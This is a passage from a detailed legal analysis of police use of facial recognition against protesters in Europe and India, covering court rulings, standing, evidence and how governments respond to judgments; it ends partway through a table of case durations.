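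The known prosecutions were of organisers. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026 with organising and leading a banned assembly, and the following month they charged Géza Buzás-Hábel, a teacher who had organised a march in Pécs. The charges against Buzás-Hábel carried up to a year in prison, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian prosecutors drop Pride-related charges* (2026). Police did not need facial recognition to find either man, because both had organised their marches openly.

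The European Commission criticised the Hungarian law early. In March 2025 a spokesperson told Euractiv that the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, as heise online's *Pride parades* reported. Another told Euronews (2025) that the AI Act prohibited live identification of protesters outside the exceptions, but that the rules on searches after the event had yet to take effect. The Hungarian government could therefore answer that it would identify people only afterwards.

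In September 2025, before the Pécs march, campaigners were still asking the Commission to sue Hungary over the AI Act and to seek an interim order suspending the Hungarian law (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). No such case appears to have followed.

A different case ended the prosecutions. The Commission had already sued Hungary over the 2021 child protection law, and in April 2026 the EU court ruled against Hungary. GCN's *Charges dropped against Budapest's Mayor for organising Pride* (2026) lists private life, freedom of expression and protection against discrimination among the rights involved. Prosecutors dropped both prosecutions in June. According to JURIST's *Hungary prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organizing 2025 Pride March* (2026), they maintained that the charges had been lawful when they brought them but accepted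 that, after the ruling, organising a Pride march was no longer a crime.

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to the centre-right Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar. On 13 October the new parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law, according to Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026). Police had banned Pride on the basis of those restrictions. But the power to search faces is in a separate statute on facial image analysis, so this change would not remove it. Unless parliament also repeals that power, police can use it against people at any other banned assembly. The EU court has never ruled on it.

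### A protest photograph in Vienna

In 1994 the Austrian government defended its photographs of Ludwig Friedl's sit-in with an assurance that nobody had entered them in a data processing system. In March 2023, police in the city where Friedl had protested photographed a man at a climate protest and later compared his picture with a central database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because they found no wrongdoing.

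The man discovered the search only when he asked to see his data. The digital rights group epicenter.works then complained on his behalf to Austria's data protection authority, which found the search unlawful. The group published the result on 30 July 2026 in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

The police had relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, which allows them to compare identification data. Parliament wrote the section with fingerprint records in mind, and it does not mention facial recognition. The Directive requires national law to specify the objectives of the processing, the data involved and the purposes. The police also pointed to their internal safeguards, but the group argued that the law itself must contain safeguards. According to epicenter.works, the authority agreed with it on both points.

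The second point reaches well beyond Austria, since police forces often answer criticism by describing their own training, access controls and internal approvals.

The group concludes that every face search under the same provision since 2020 lacked a valid legal basis. That follows from the authority's reasoning, although the case concerned one man's complaint. The ministry could challenge the decision in the Federal Administrative Court, but it is unclear whether it did.

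The Austrian parliament could also get around the decision easily, because the authority objected to the missing legal basis, not to searching for protesters in principle. A new statute that explicitly covers facial recognition and sets out safeguards could make similar searches lawful. Police would then have to show that each search was strictly necessary, and a search that led to an abandoned case against a climate protester would be difficult to justify.

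Epicenter.works also describes an Austrian who spent two months in prison after facial recognition wrongly identified him as the leader of a criminal organisation. Investigators with no other leads may find the result of a retrospective search convincing, and a person arrested far from home may find it hard to prove the mistake.

### Looking for rioters in France

In October 2026, a French protest movement that had begun in secondary schools merged with demonstrations over the cost of living, and on the weekend of 17 October some of the protests turned into rioting and looting. An Agence France-Presse reporter visited the Paris police unit searching for the looters, and The Korea Times published the report as *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026).

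A dozen specialists were working from videos on TikTok, Instagram, Discord and other platforms. They checked where each clip came from, looked for a matching crime, and used some of the 80,000 cameras they could access to follow suspects through the streets and the transport system. One officer had tracked four young people with their haul almost to their homes. The authorities also set up a platform where witnesses could upload recordings, and the prime minister assigned more than 200 investigators to the search.

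The only facial recognition in the report is a plan announced by the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, for police to compare their database of mugshots with images on social media. The officers whom the reporter watched were working by eye. EU law's strict rules on biometric data do not apply to that, because no software measures anyone's face. An officer who follows a marcher home from camera to camera may learn more about that person than a face search would reveal.

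In *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), La Quadrature du Net describes the announcement as a plan to identify people taking part in the protest movement. The news report supports a narrower aim, finding looters. The legal difference is large. A search for someone filmed emptying a shop has a specific purpose and concerns a fairly serious offence, and it could well be strictly necessary if investigators had no other lead. If police ran every face in a video of the march through the database, they would be identifying people because they had protested.

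The police search a file known as the TAJ, which records people involved in earlier criminal investigations. In *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026), La Quadrature du Net points out that it can include people whom police once took to a station but whom nobody prosecuted. A search may therefore identify an experienced demonstrator who was once held and released and who merely stood near the looting of a shop, but it will not identify a teenage looter who has never had contact with the police.

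The group also cites an estimate from the investigative outlet Disclose of up to one million such searches in 2024. One million would be more than 2,700 a day, over three times the rate that the Home Office reports for the United Kingdom. The EU court has said that such processing is strictly necessary only in a limited number of cases. Even if there was a good reason for each of a million searches, it is hard to believe that officers carefully considered whether they could do without each one.

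Some of the searches may also have broken French law. Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* reports Disclose's finding that officers photograph people in the street with police devices and match them against the TAJ. The Code of Criminal Procedure lets only specially authorised officers consult the file in this way, and only during an investigation. The AI Act's ban might not cover these checks, because it applies to identification at a distance and without the person's active involvement. An officer stopping someone and holding up a phone is a borderline case under that definition.

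French investigators will face little extra supervision even after December 2027, because most searches for rioters start with an unknown face in a video of a crime, and the Act exempts such searches from outside approval.

### Who enforces the rules

National data protection authorities are the main enforcers. The Directive requires each country to have an independent authority that can investigate the police and take complaints from anyone. This spared the complainant in the Austrian case from having to sue the ministry. The AI Act requires states to appoint either their data protection authority or another equally independent body to oversee police use of biometric systems.

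The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses, but each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined and by how much. A government can therefore exempt its police from fines.

People can also go to the national courts, but this depends on judges being willing to raise EU law. In the litigation over Budapest Pride, Hungary's Supreme Court considered the case outside the EU court's jurisdiction, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). When a national court takes that view, protesters have to rely on the Commission to sue. The Commission chooses its own cases, and in Hungary it pursued the child protection law but not the facial recognition powers.

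### Where national security falls outside EU law

Neither law covers national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. The Directive does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and the AI Act exempts systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that scanned a march with its own cameras to look for foreign agents would probably fall outside both laws.

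The national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, which makes it difficult for a government to have the police scan an unwelcome protest by calling it a security threat. If officers use the same system to fine marchers or find thieves, they are enforcing the criminal law and the ban applies. The EU court also held in La Quadrature du Net, a 2020 case about the retention of phone and internet data, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by stating that a measure protects national security.

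The exemption is harder to limit when an intelligence service runs the system and passes a few names to the police. The scan itself might then fall outside EU law, and the Directive would cover only what officers did with the names. The Convention has no comparable gap. The Grand Chamber applied it to British and Swedish intelligence agencies in the bulk interception cases, so a marcher in Paris scanned by a secret service could still complain to Strasbourg if he found out about it.

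## Proving secret use and having standing to sue

A protester can complain about a secret facial recognition scan only if they find out about it, and most never will. Someone whom police identify with the software usually sees only what follows, such as a summons or an arrest at work, and sees nothing if police don't act on the match. A court may therefore refuse to hear the complaint because the person cannot show that police did anything to them. If the court does hear it, the person must still persuade the judges that police used the software.

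### Who counts as a victim

Under Article 34 of the Convention, the Strasbourg Court hears complaints from people who claim to be victims of a violation. The state's action must normally have affected them, directly or indirectly. They generally cannot challenge a law in the abstract just because they disapprove of it. If the Court applied that rule strictly to secret surveillance, governments would be harder to sue the better they hid it.

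The Court relaxed the rule in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), in which a group of German lawyers challenged a law on the secret interception of letters and phone calls. They could not show that the authorities had intercepted their own. The judges accepted that such a law threatens everyone it might be applied to, and that this threat can itself be an interference. The lawyers still lost, because the Court considered the German safeguards adequate.

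Some later decisions followed *Klass*, while others required a reasonable likelihood that the security services had collected information about the applicant. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the applicant suspected that the authorities were intercepting his calls, and the Court considered both the risk to him and the remedies available in the UK. It reasoned that if people cannot challenge secret surveillance in their own country, widespread suspicion of abuse is not unjustified, and the Court should look more closely even if the actual risk is low.

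In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the Grand Chamber adopted the *Kennedy* approach for all such cases and set out two conditions:

1. The law must be capable of affecting the applicant, either because they belong to a group it targets or because the system reaches every user of a service.
2. The Court then considers the remedies at home. If there is no effective remedy, the applicant need not show any risk that the authorities watched them. If there is one, they must show that their personal situation puts them potentially at risk.

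Zakharov had standing to sue because Russia could intercept the calls of every mobile phone user and offered no effective remedy. The same reasoning would apply to a passenger on the Moscow underground, since all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition by September 2020 and the law did not require police to record its use. But the Court can consider only events before 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention.

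A London marcher who suspects that police later ran a facial recognition search on protest footage would be in a weaker position. The British government would cite data access requests, complaints to the data protection regulator and court action as remedies. If the judges considered these effective, the marcher would need evidence of personal risk, such as a custody photograph on the Police National Database and attendance at a march that police had filmed. That would still be much easier than proving a search took place. The marcher could also argue that the remedies are unreliable, since in John Catt's case the government found four more records after the UK Supreme Court had ruled.

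People who face charges have a further problem, because complaining about a face match might mean admitting that they were at the protest. The European Court of Human Rights' *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025), a summary by the Court's registry, explains that in *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), a case about a closed communications network, the applicants could complain without admitting that they had used the network. It was enough that police had arrested and accused them on the basis of its data, and requiring an admission would have compelled them to incriminate themselves. A protester could make the same argument about a disputed face match.

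### How the judges inferred facial recognition in *Glukhin*

Nikolay Glukhin did not need the relaxed rule, because the police had plainly acted against him. However, he could not prove how they had found him. The European Court of Human Rights asked the Russian government whether police had used facial recognition, and the government did not answer. The judges then inferred from several pieces of evidence that police had used it in both the search of the Telegram pictures and the live match on the underground.

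| Evidence | Which use it supported | Its value if a government denied use |
|---|---|---|
| Police named the man in anonymous pictures within two days and gave no method | Search of the pictures | Strong, unless police explained how they did it |
| The law did not require police to record face searches or give people access to a record | Both | Unchanged |
| The government did not deny using the software | Both | None |
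| OVD-Info had reported many similar cases | Mainly the search | Unchanged, but it shows a pattern, not what happened to one person |
| Glukhin said officers had told him that the cameras found him | Live match | Weaker, since it would be his word against theirs |
| The government's legal defence cited the decree on identifying people with underground cameras | Live match | Much weaker |

The judges treated the citation of the decree as an implicit admission that police had used the cameras, since there would otherwise have been little reason to rely on it. They also gave weight to Glukhin's attempt to challenge the police methods in the Russian courts, which had summarily dismissed it. They accepted his account only "in the particular circumstances of the case".

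The evidence for the search was good but not conclusive, since another activist could have recognised him or an informant could have named him to the police. The police reported only that "operational-search activities" had identified him, a phrase OVD-Info found repeatedly in protest files. The evidence for the live match depended more on the government's behaviour. Officers had been to his home an hour before the arrest, so they might have found him at the station by ordinary means. A government that defended itself properly might have defeated this second finding, to which the judges applied their strictest standard of justification.

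### What if the government denies it?

A bare denial would probably not be enough. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), about a death in police custody, the Strasbourg Court held that when only the authorities know what happened, they must give a convincing explanation. The same reasoning fits an unexplained identification, although a death in custody is far more serious and the Court has not said that it would treat the two alike. A denial backed by a credible account, such as a statement from an officer who knew the protester, would be much harder to overcome.

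After environmental protests in 2021, Serbian authorities charged hundreds of people with what amounted to jaywalking. The government denied using facial recognition, and the data protection authority concluded that officers had recognised the protesters by direct observation. Privacy International's *Protest Surveillance into Courts* (2024) gives a defence lawyer's reasons for doubting this. Police had not identified most of the protesters on the spot, and local officers elsewhere in Serbia arrested many people who had demonstrated in Belgrade. In court, officers could not or would not explain the identifications, and some attributed them to an unnamed person "from the IT department".

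This evidence suggests facial recognition, but police might instead have sent the footage to local stations, where officers recognised people they knew. Defendants did not have to prove which method police used, because Serbian law required direct observation, and appeal courts overturned many of the fines because there had been none. A protester who has been charged may therefore do better contesting the charge in a national court, where the prosecution has the burden of proof, than bringing a privacy claim that requires proof of the surveillance.

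A pending case may show how the Strasbourg Court now handles disputed claims of secret surveillance. In February 2026 the Court asked the government of Cyprus and the journalist Makarios Drousiotis to answer questions about his claim of unlawful surveillance, according to KiprInform's *ECHR brings formal case against Cyprus over journalist Makarios Drousiotis’ surveillance claims* (2026). The case is not about facial recognition, but if Cyprus disputes his account, the judges may have to decide how much evidence a person needs to support such a claim.

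### Open scans are easier to challenge

When police put up signs announcing facial recognition, they remove most of the difficulty of proving its use and having standing to sue. In the 2026 High Court case, the police accepted that both claimants were victims, although only Shaun Thompson could point to having been stopped. The case concerned only the force's policy on overt deployments, so that concession did not cover covert ones.

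Standing did not lead to a ruling on Thompson's stop, because in December 2024 the two sides agreed that the claimants would withdraw the original complaints, including the one about the stop. The terms included a payment to Thompson.

Even when police use facial recognition openly, a person may be unable to prove that the software scanned their face. Edward Bridges could not, because South Wales Police had deleted the footage after 31 days, long before he sued. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the force eventually conceded that it had probably scanned him at least once. The judges would have let him sue even without that concession, because he had been close enough to the cameras to have reasonable grounds to fear a scan.

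This solution is sensible, because otherwise deleting data to protect people's privacy would also stop them from suing. The Court of Appeal noted in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* that, by the time of the appeal, the force could not check whether it had scanned Bridges. A marcher who can prove where and when they walked past a signposted camera should therefore have standing in England. People don't have that kind of proof when footage is searched later.

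### How a face match reaches a criminal trial

Police can use facial recognition to identify someone and then prove the case without mentioning the software. The Moscow court convicted Glukhin partly on screenshots from Telegram and from cameras in the underground. A judge can compare such pictures with the defendant, so the prosecution does not need to present the facial recognition match, and the defence may never learn of it.

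Privacy International argues that this secrecy undermines the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the Convention. The prosecution and defence must have equal opportunities to present their case, and each must be able to see and comment on the other's evidence. The group interviewed lawyers and activists and studied court records in countries including Russia, Serbia, India, Thailand, Uganda, France and the United Kingdom. It makes three further objections:

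- Police may select or lose material that would help the defendant. In a British case, a court acquitted two Black Lives Matter protesters of assaulting officers after finding that the prosecution had deliberately withheld body camera footage.
- Surveillance evidence can keep someone in custody before any trial tests it. A Ugandan campaigner told the group that police had arrested some protesters after misidentifying them, and that few of the cases she knew of had reached trial.
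- Companies may control the equipment and the data. Serbia did not disclose its contract with Huawei, which supplied cameras to its police, so defendants could not find out what the system did.

Much of this evidence concerns phone spyware, social media and body cameras, so it does not show how often face matches lead to unfair convictions. The group cites the strongest indication of this, a Reuters review of about 2,000 Moscow protest cases. In hundreds of them, the authorities had used video surveillance, including facial recognition, as evidence.

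The group also misdescribes part of *Glukhin*. It reports that Glukhin brought a fair trial complaint about the surveillance evidence and that the Strasbourg Court did not examine it. The fair trial complaint the Court left undecided was about the absence of a prosecutor at his hearing. The Court has therefore not turned down an opportunity to rule on face matches as evidence in a protest trial.

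The fair trial argument matters most when the match may be wrong. If the software returns five similar faces and an officer chooses one, as in Hungary, the other four are useful to the defence, as are the scores and the quality of the original picture. Without this information, a defence lawyer can argue that the person in the picture looks different from the defendant but cannot show that the software found somebody else almost as similar.

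### When a breach of privacy leads judges to exclude evidence

The Convention does not require courts to exclude evidence merely because police obtained it unlawfully. National law decides what is admissible, and the Strasbourg Court asks whether the trial as a whole was fair. In *Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000), police had secretly recorded a suspect without a proper legal basis, and the recording was in effect the only evidence. The Court found a violation of his right to private life but not of his right to a fair trial, because the recording was strong evidence and there was no risk that it was unreliable. It reached the same two conclusions in *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001), *Bykov v. Russia* (2009) and *Dragojević v. Croatia* (2015).

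The judges consider whether the defendant could contest the evidence, how reliable it is and whether the conviction depended on it. They may also weigh the public interest in punishing the offence. A protester has better arguments than Khan had on some of these points, because a similarity score is less reliable than a recording of someone's own voice and the public has little interest in punishing a failure to give notice of a protest. But the prosecution may rely on a clear photograph, which is reliable however the police found the protester's name.

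Courts are stricter when defendants cannot test technical evidence. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), a Turkish court had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, largely because he had allegedly used an encrypted messaging app. The Grand Chamber found the trial unfair because he had no real opportunity to challenge the electronic evidence. The EU Court of Justice set a similar rule for unlawfully retained phone and internet data in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). Judges must disregard such data if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively, it belongs to a technical field the judges do not know, and it is likely to decisively influence their findings. A secret face match could meet all three conditions.

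Privacy International wants a much stricter rule, under which using unlawfully gathered surveillance evidence would automatically make a trial unfair. This would deter police from unlawful searches, but it could also free a murderer because an officer skipped an approval. It seems better for courts to always exclude the results of unlawful face searches in prosecutions for peaceful protest offences, and to weigh the seriousness of the crime in other cases.

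Excluding the evidence can also end the privacy complaint. In *Ben Faiza v. France* (2018), French courts excluded data from a tracking device that police had installed without proper authorisation. The Strasbourg Court held that this was enough redress, so the defendant could no longer claim to be a victim of that surveillance.

Many criminal courts can decide whether evidence is admissible but not whether the surveillance violated privacy, so a defendant may need a separate claim for damages if the trial court admits the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Relationship between Article 8 (targeted secret surveillance) and Article 6* (2025) explains that people who reasonably raised the surveillance at their trial may wait for the final judgment before the four-month limit for applying to the Court starts to run. A protester who suspects a face search should therefore object to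 it at trial, even if the objection is likely to fail.

### Logs, notification and disclosure

Police could remove most of the uncertainty by logging every search. A useful entry would include the date, officer, reason, picture, database, candidates and their scores, and result. The Council of Europe's 2021 guidelines call for a traceable process, and from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require police to document searches made after the event. For live scans, police should log the time, place and watchlist but not the faces of passers-by, because logging faces would create the record that deletion is meant to prevent.

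A log is of little use to people who do not know they are in it, so police should notify anyone they identify at a protest, including people they never charge. The Austrian climate protester found out about the search of his picture only because he asked for his data. Investigators can have good reasons to wait, for example if a suspect might destroy evidence, but they should notify the person once that risk has passed. Notifying everyone the software wrongly suggested as a match would be less sensible, because police would have to look up and contact people they had already ruled out.

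People facing charges also need the log entry itself, the software's error rates and, if necessary, an independent expert. Privacy International asks for the logs, expert review and a search for material that helps the defence. Biometric Update's *Civil liberties network calls for radical transparency* reports that the network also wants police to publish technical specifications and error rates. The right to see evidence is not absolute, and police may object that disclosure reveals their methods. But disclosing that officers compared a picture with a custody database reveals little about those methods, and a judge can restrict access to more sensitive details.

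Logging should come first, because police cannot notify people about searches or disclose them without a record. A log would also let honest forces disprove false allegations. If a force kept no log and could not explain how it had identified a protester, a judge could infer that it had used facial recognition, as the Strasbourg judges did in *Glukhin*.

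## What governments change after a ruling

A state that loses in Strasbourg has to put things right itself, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers.

### What the losing state owes

Article 46 of the Convention obliges a state to obey a final judgment against it. The state must pay any money the court awarded, normally within three months, and owes interest if it pays late. It must also repair the harm to the applicant as far as it can, which for Nikolay Glukhin would mean reopening his conviction and deleting the pictures the police kept of him. It must also change the law or practice that caused the violation, to prevent further violations.

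The government chooses how to carry out the ruling. It should send the Committee of Ministers an action plan within six months, then an action report when it thinks it has done enough. Campaign groups can also write to the Committee, which matters because the Committee does not inspect police databases itself. The Committee discusses the most serious cases at its quarterly meetings, under a procedure called enhanced supervision.

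The backlog of judgments and settlements that states have yet to carry out in full is barely shrinking. It stood at 3,916 at the end of 2024, according to Scottish Legal News' *Council of Europe*. The Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026) shows that the Committee received 921 new cases in 2025 and closed 949, which would reduce the total by 28. Another 3,025 cases against Russia are counted separately.

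Of the cases closed in 2025, 194 were leading cases, which reveal a new problem and often require a new law or practice. Most of the rest repeated known problems, so closing them did not necessarily help anyone else. According to the Council of Europe's *Widespread progress implementing European Court of Human Rights rulings, but challenges remain*, more than 500 leading cases have been open for over five years.

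The Committee has little power over a government that refuses to comply with a ruling. In 2019 the Strasbourg Court called for Türkiye to release Osman Kavala, a philanthropist detained over the Gezi Park protests of 2013. In 2022 the Committee sent the case back to the Court, which confirmed that Türkiye had not complied. The Committee discussed his case at each of its human rights meetings in 2025, and he was still in prison at the end of the year.

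### Russia after *Glukhin*

Russia stopped being a member of the Council of Europe on 16 March 2022 and left the Convention six months later. It still has to obey judgments about what it did before leaving the Convention, including the one that awarded Glukhin €16,200 in damages and costs.

There is no sign that Russia has paid Glukhin. It stopped communicating with the Committee of Ministers in March 2022, and laws it passed that June bar the authorities from carrying out Strasbourg judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. Glukhin's became final in October 2023, so an official who paid him would break Russian law. By the end of 2025 the Committee lacked full payment information in 1,748 Russian cases, and the Council of Europe put the unpaid total, with interest, at over three billion euros.

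The Committee has not persuaded Russia to change its law either. In 2025 it examined 82 judgments about Russian police operations, including *Roman Zakharov*, and repeated that Russia urgently needed comprehensive reform. One of the statutes it wants Russia to repeal or amend governs "operational-search activities", the term police used to explain how they had identified Glukhin.

The police also kept using the cameras against critics. In March 2024 the rights project OVD-Info reported that Moscow police had detained people who attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and that officers had traced some of them by facial recognition. Those people cannot complain to the Strasbourg court, because this happened after September 2022. UN human rights bodies can still examine Russia's conduct, but they have even less power than the court to change it.

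Russia would probably have ignored any ruling by then, so *Glukhin* shows very little about how a government that still accepts the Court's authority would respond to losing a facial recognition case. No current member state appears to have lost such a case in Strasbourg, so the nearest evidence comes from rulings on police records and interception.

### British police records

The United Kingdom usually complies in the end. The Committee has closed 497 of the 509 cases it has received against the country. The ministry responsible for the subject makes the changes, and the Ministry of Justice provides what the UK Government's *Responding to human rights judgments* calls "light-touch coordination". The cases on police records have gone less smoothly.

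In response to *S. and Marper*, Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Police in England and Wales must now destroy the DNA profiles and fingerprints of most people who are not convicted, but they may keep those of some people charged with serious offences for a few years.

But the Act did not cover custody photographs, which police search with facial recognition. In 2012 the High Court ruled in *RMC* that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping photographs of people who were not prosecuted was unlawful. The Home Office responded in 2017 by letting such people ask for deletion. Police therefore have to delete an innocent person's fingerprints without being asked, but can generally keep the photograph until that person applies to have it deleted.

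Northern Ireland passed its own limits on keeping DNA and fingerprints in 2013 but had not brought them into force more than ten years later, partly out of concern that deleting old material would harm investigations into killings during the Troubles. This is one reason why the 2008 judgment in *S. and Marper* is still open. The Committee supervises it together with *Gaughran* under the enhanced procedure. The UK Government's *Action Plan, The Gaughran group of cases* (2024) covered both. By submitting a plan instead of a final report, the government in effect accepted that it had more to do. At the end of 2025, the Council of Europe still listed among the main British problems that DNA profiles, fingerprints and photographs were kept after minor offences without any real review.

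By contrast, the Committee closed *Catt*, the case closest to protest, in 2025 after some police bodies had trained staff and hired more people to review records and handle deletion requests. These changes responded to the judges' criticism that John Catt's right to have his records reviewed had achieved little in practice.

It is harder to say how much the ruling changed. The UK Government's *Action Report, Catt v the United Kingdom* (2025) relies heavily on the Data Protection Act 2018. Parliament passed that Act eight months before the Strasbourg judgment, mainly because EU law required new rules on police data. The training and staffing more likely resulted from the case. Only an outside check of the database could establish whether they have led police to delete the records of other peaceful protesters.

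### Bulk interception in Britain and Sweden

Both governments that lost the 2021 bulk interception cases changed their law, and both still intercept in bulk.

Sweden's parliament amended the law to address each of the three faults the Grand Chamber had found. The new rules clarify when the signals agency must destroy material that contains no personal data, require the agency to protect people's privacy when it shares intelligence abroad, and set up an independent review after the event. The Committee closed the case in 2025, which left Sweden with no judgments to carry out. Of the changes described here, this one can most confidently be attributed to a ruling, because the amendments match the judges' objections one by one.

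Britain made its biggest change, the 2016 Act that introduced approval by judges, while the case was still pending in Strasbourg. The lawsuit may have contributed, but so did Edward Snowden's disclosures and several official reviews. The main change left to make after the judgment concerned the protection of journalists. In 2023 the government amended the 2016 Act so that intelligence agencies generally need independent approval before they search intercepted material for journalists' confidential information or sources.

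Campaigners who had hoped to end bulk interception got better rules for it, which was all the Grand Chamber had required.

### New rules for live scans after *Bridges*

Edward Bridges won in an English court, so the Committee of Ministers had no part in what followed. South Wales Police paused its use of live facial recognition, then resumed under a new policy. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, published national guidance on who may go on a watchlist and where officers may use the cameras, the two gaps the Court of Appeal had found.

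No official was responsible for checking whether other forces had also applied the ruling. In June 2024, almost four years after the ruling, the Metropolitan Police admitted in a letter to lawyers who were suing it that parts of its policy were unclear and could make the policy look more permissive than the force intended.

### Did the Thompson claim change London's policy?

The London case is sometimes held up as proof that suing the police can change what they do before any judge rules. The dates in the High Court judgment support only part of that claim:

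- 23 February 2024: officers wrongly stop Shaun Thompson near London Bridge.
- 14 March: the police decide to review their facial recognition policy.
- 24 May: Thompson and Silkie Carlo issue their claim.
- 4 June: the police ask them to put the case on hold during the review. They refuse.
- 22 July: a judge puts it on hold until 11 September, the date by which the police expect to finish.
- 11 September: the police publish the new policy.
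- 18 December: the two sides agree to settle the original complaints, with a payment to Thompson.

The police decided on the review ten weeks before the claim, so the claim cannot have caused that decision. Thompson's stop, 20 days before the decision, might have prompted it. The review was meant to consider whether the policy needed adjusting in light of operational experience, which could include a wrongful stop. The judges did not say whether the police already knew in March that he might sue.

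The lawsuit could still have affected the timing and content of the policy. The police had given a court a completion date, which would have been embarrassing to miss, and they met it to the day. The lawsuit also challenged the loose limits on watchlists and locations, and the new policy has detailed sections on both. But the court in *Bridges* had identified the same two weaknesses in 2020, so a competent review would have dealt with them anyway. Comparing drafts from before and after 24 May would help to settle this. Without that comparison, the most likely explanation is that the lawsuit sped up a change that had already begun and made it more precise.

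The change also helped the police, because the case settled without a court deciding whether the rules in force when officers stopped Thompson were lawful. A force that rewrites its rules during a case may protect the public better and also make its own position much easier to defend.

### Four kinds of outcome

| Ruling | What followed | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Glukhin* (Russia) | No reported payment, no reform, continued use against critics | Defiance |
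| *Centrum för rättvisa* (Sweden) | Three faults in the law corrected | Compliance, through rules that permit the practice |
| *Big Brother Watch* (UK) | New Act before the judgment, extra protection for journalists after it | Compliance, through rules that permit the practice |
| *Bridges* (UK) | New policies and national guidance | Rules rewritten to permit the practice |
| *Catt* (UK) | Training and more staff | Compliance, mostly by administrative means |
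| *S. and Marper* (UK) | Limits in England and Wales in 2012, Northern Ireland far behind | Partial compliance, then delay |
| *Gaughran* (UK) | Action plan, case still open | Delay |

Whether a government can comply by rewriting its rules depends on what the judges objected to. In *Bridges* and the interception cases, the main fault was in the rules, so a government could improve them and continue the practice. In *S. and Marper*, *Catt* and *Gaughran*, the Court found that keeping the data was unjustified. Complying with those judgments means deleting records that police would like to keep, which has been slower. Seven cases are too few to prove a pattern, particularly as Northern Ireland's politics account for some of the delay, but it makes sense that governments find it easier to write a policy than to give up information.

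### India, where no European court has a say

In July 2026, students protested at Jantar Mantar, a designated protest site in Delhi, over the leak of a medical school entrance exam. A group called the Cockroach Janta Party led the protest, according to The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026). Police brought facial recognition cameras, surveillance vans and mobile command vehicles. Sharma's *Facial Tech At Protest Sparks Privacy Row* (2026) reported that police said the technology had helped to keep "anti-social elements" out of the site.

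The police told India's Supreme Court that between 20 and 26 July the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records, 92 of whom were linked to more than ten cases each. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports their defence that the system held data only on people accused of serious offences and did not create or keep profiles of everyone present. Even if that is right, the cameras must have scanned other protesters to find the 2,873. Being accused is also different from being convicted or wanted. Under London's policy, police mostly look for people who are currently wanted by them or the courts, or who are under legal restrictions, whereas Delhi's system seems to have flagged people for their past.

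A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of India's parliament, has asked the Supreme Court to halt facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until parliament passes a law that authorises and regulates it. According to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026), he says that no existing law allows it and that police had earlier described the technology as a tool for tracing missing people and identifying the dead. Police had also confirmed, in answer to an information request, that they had not assessed its effect on privacy.

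The legal test resembles the European one. In *Puttaswamy* (2017), India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and held that the state may limit it only by law, for a legitimate purpose and in proportion. The judges discussed *S. and Marper*, so Strasbourg rulings can influence an Indian case even though they are not binding there. The police say they lawfully hold the biometric data of people with records. That does not answer the plea's main point, because a law that lets police keep a suspect's picture does not necessarily let them search a crowd for that face.

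The government has also used Austria's argument about Ludwig Friedl. It told the Delhi High Court, which was hearing a separate petition, that police routinely film every protest and that claiming privacy in a public space was "ironical" (Thapliyal, 2026, *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*). Four days later the High Court suggested that the petitioner study the police procedures and the data protection act and file a new case (Prasad, 2026, *Jantar Mantar Protests*). The act may not help much, since it lets the government exempt state bodies.

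On 3 November the Supreme Court formally asked the authorities to respond to a plea against facial surveillance at protest sites. One of the judges, Joymalya Bagchi, asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in a public place (Jain, 2026, *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*).

If the protesters win, the Supreme Court can order the police to stop, which is a stronger remedy than Glukhin received. If they lose, they will have nowhere else to take their case, because India has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee and no regional human rights court covers the country.

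## How fast courts act compared with police deployment

Police can put up new cameras in a few months, while the main European cases on comparable surveillance have taken between two and twelve years from the first claim to the last judgment. Roughly fifteen weeks after Delhi police scanned the faces of a protest crowd, India's Supreme Court asked the authorities to answer a plea about the practice.

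### Six cases from start to finish

The table measures time from the act the claimant complained about and from their first claim in any court. Nikolay Glukhin was a defendant in the Russian courts, so his first claim is his application to Strasbourg. The count for *Big Brother Watch* starts with Edward Snowden's disclosures, because nobody outside the agencies could have complained about the details before then.

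| Case | Contested act | First claim | Last judgment | Years from claim | Years from act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roman Zakharov* (Russia) | April 1999: order on interception equipment | December 2003 | 4 December 2015 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| *Big Brother Watch* (UK) | June 2013: bulk interception revealed | September 2013 | 25 May 2021 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| *Catt* (UK) | 2005: first entries on the database | Late 2010 | 24 January 2019 | About 8 | About 14 |
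| *Bridges* (UK) | 21 December 2017: scan in Cardiff | October 2018 | 11 August 2020 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
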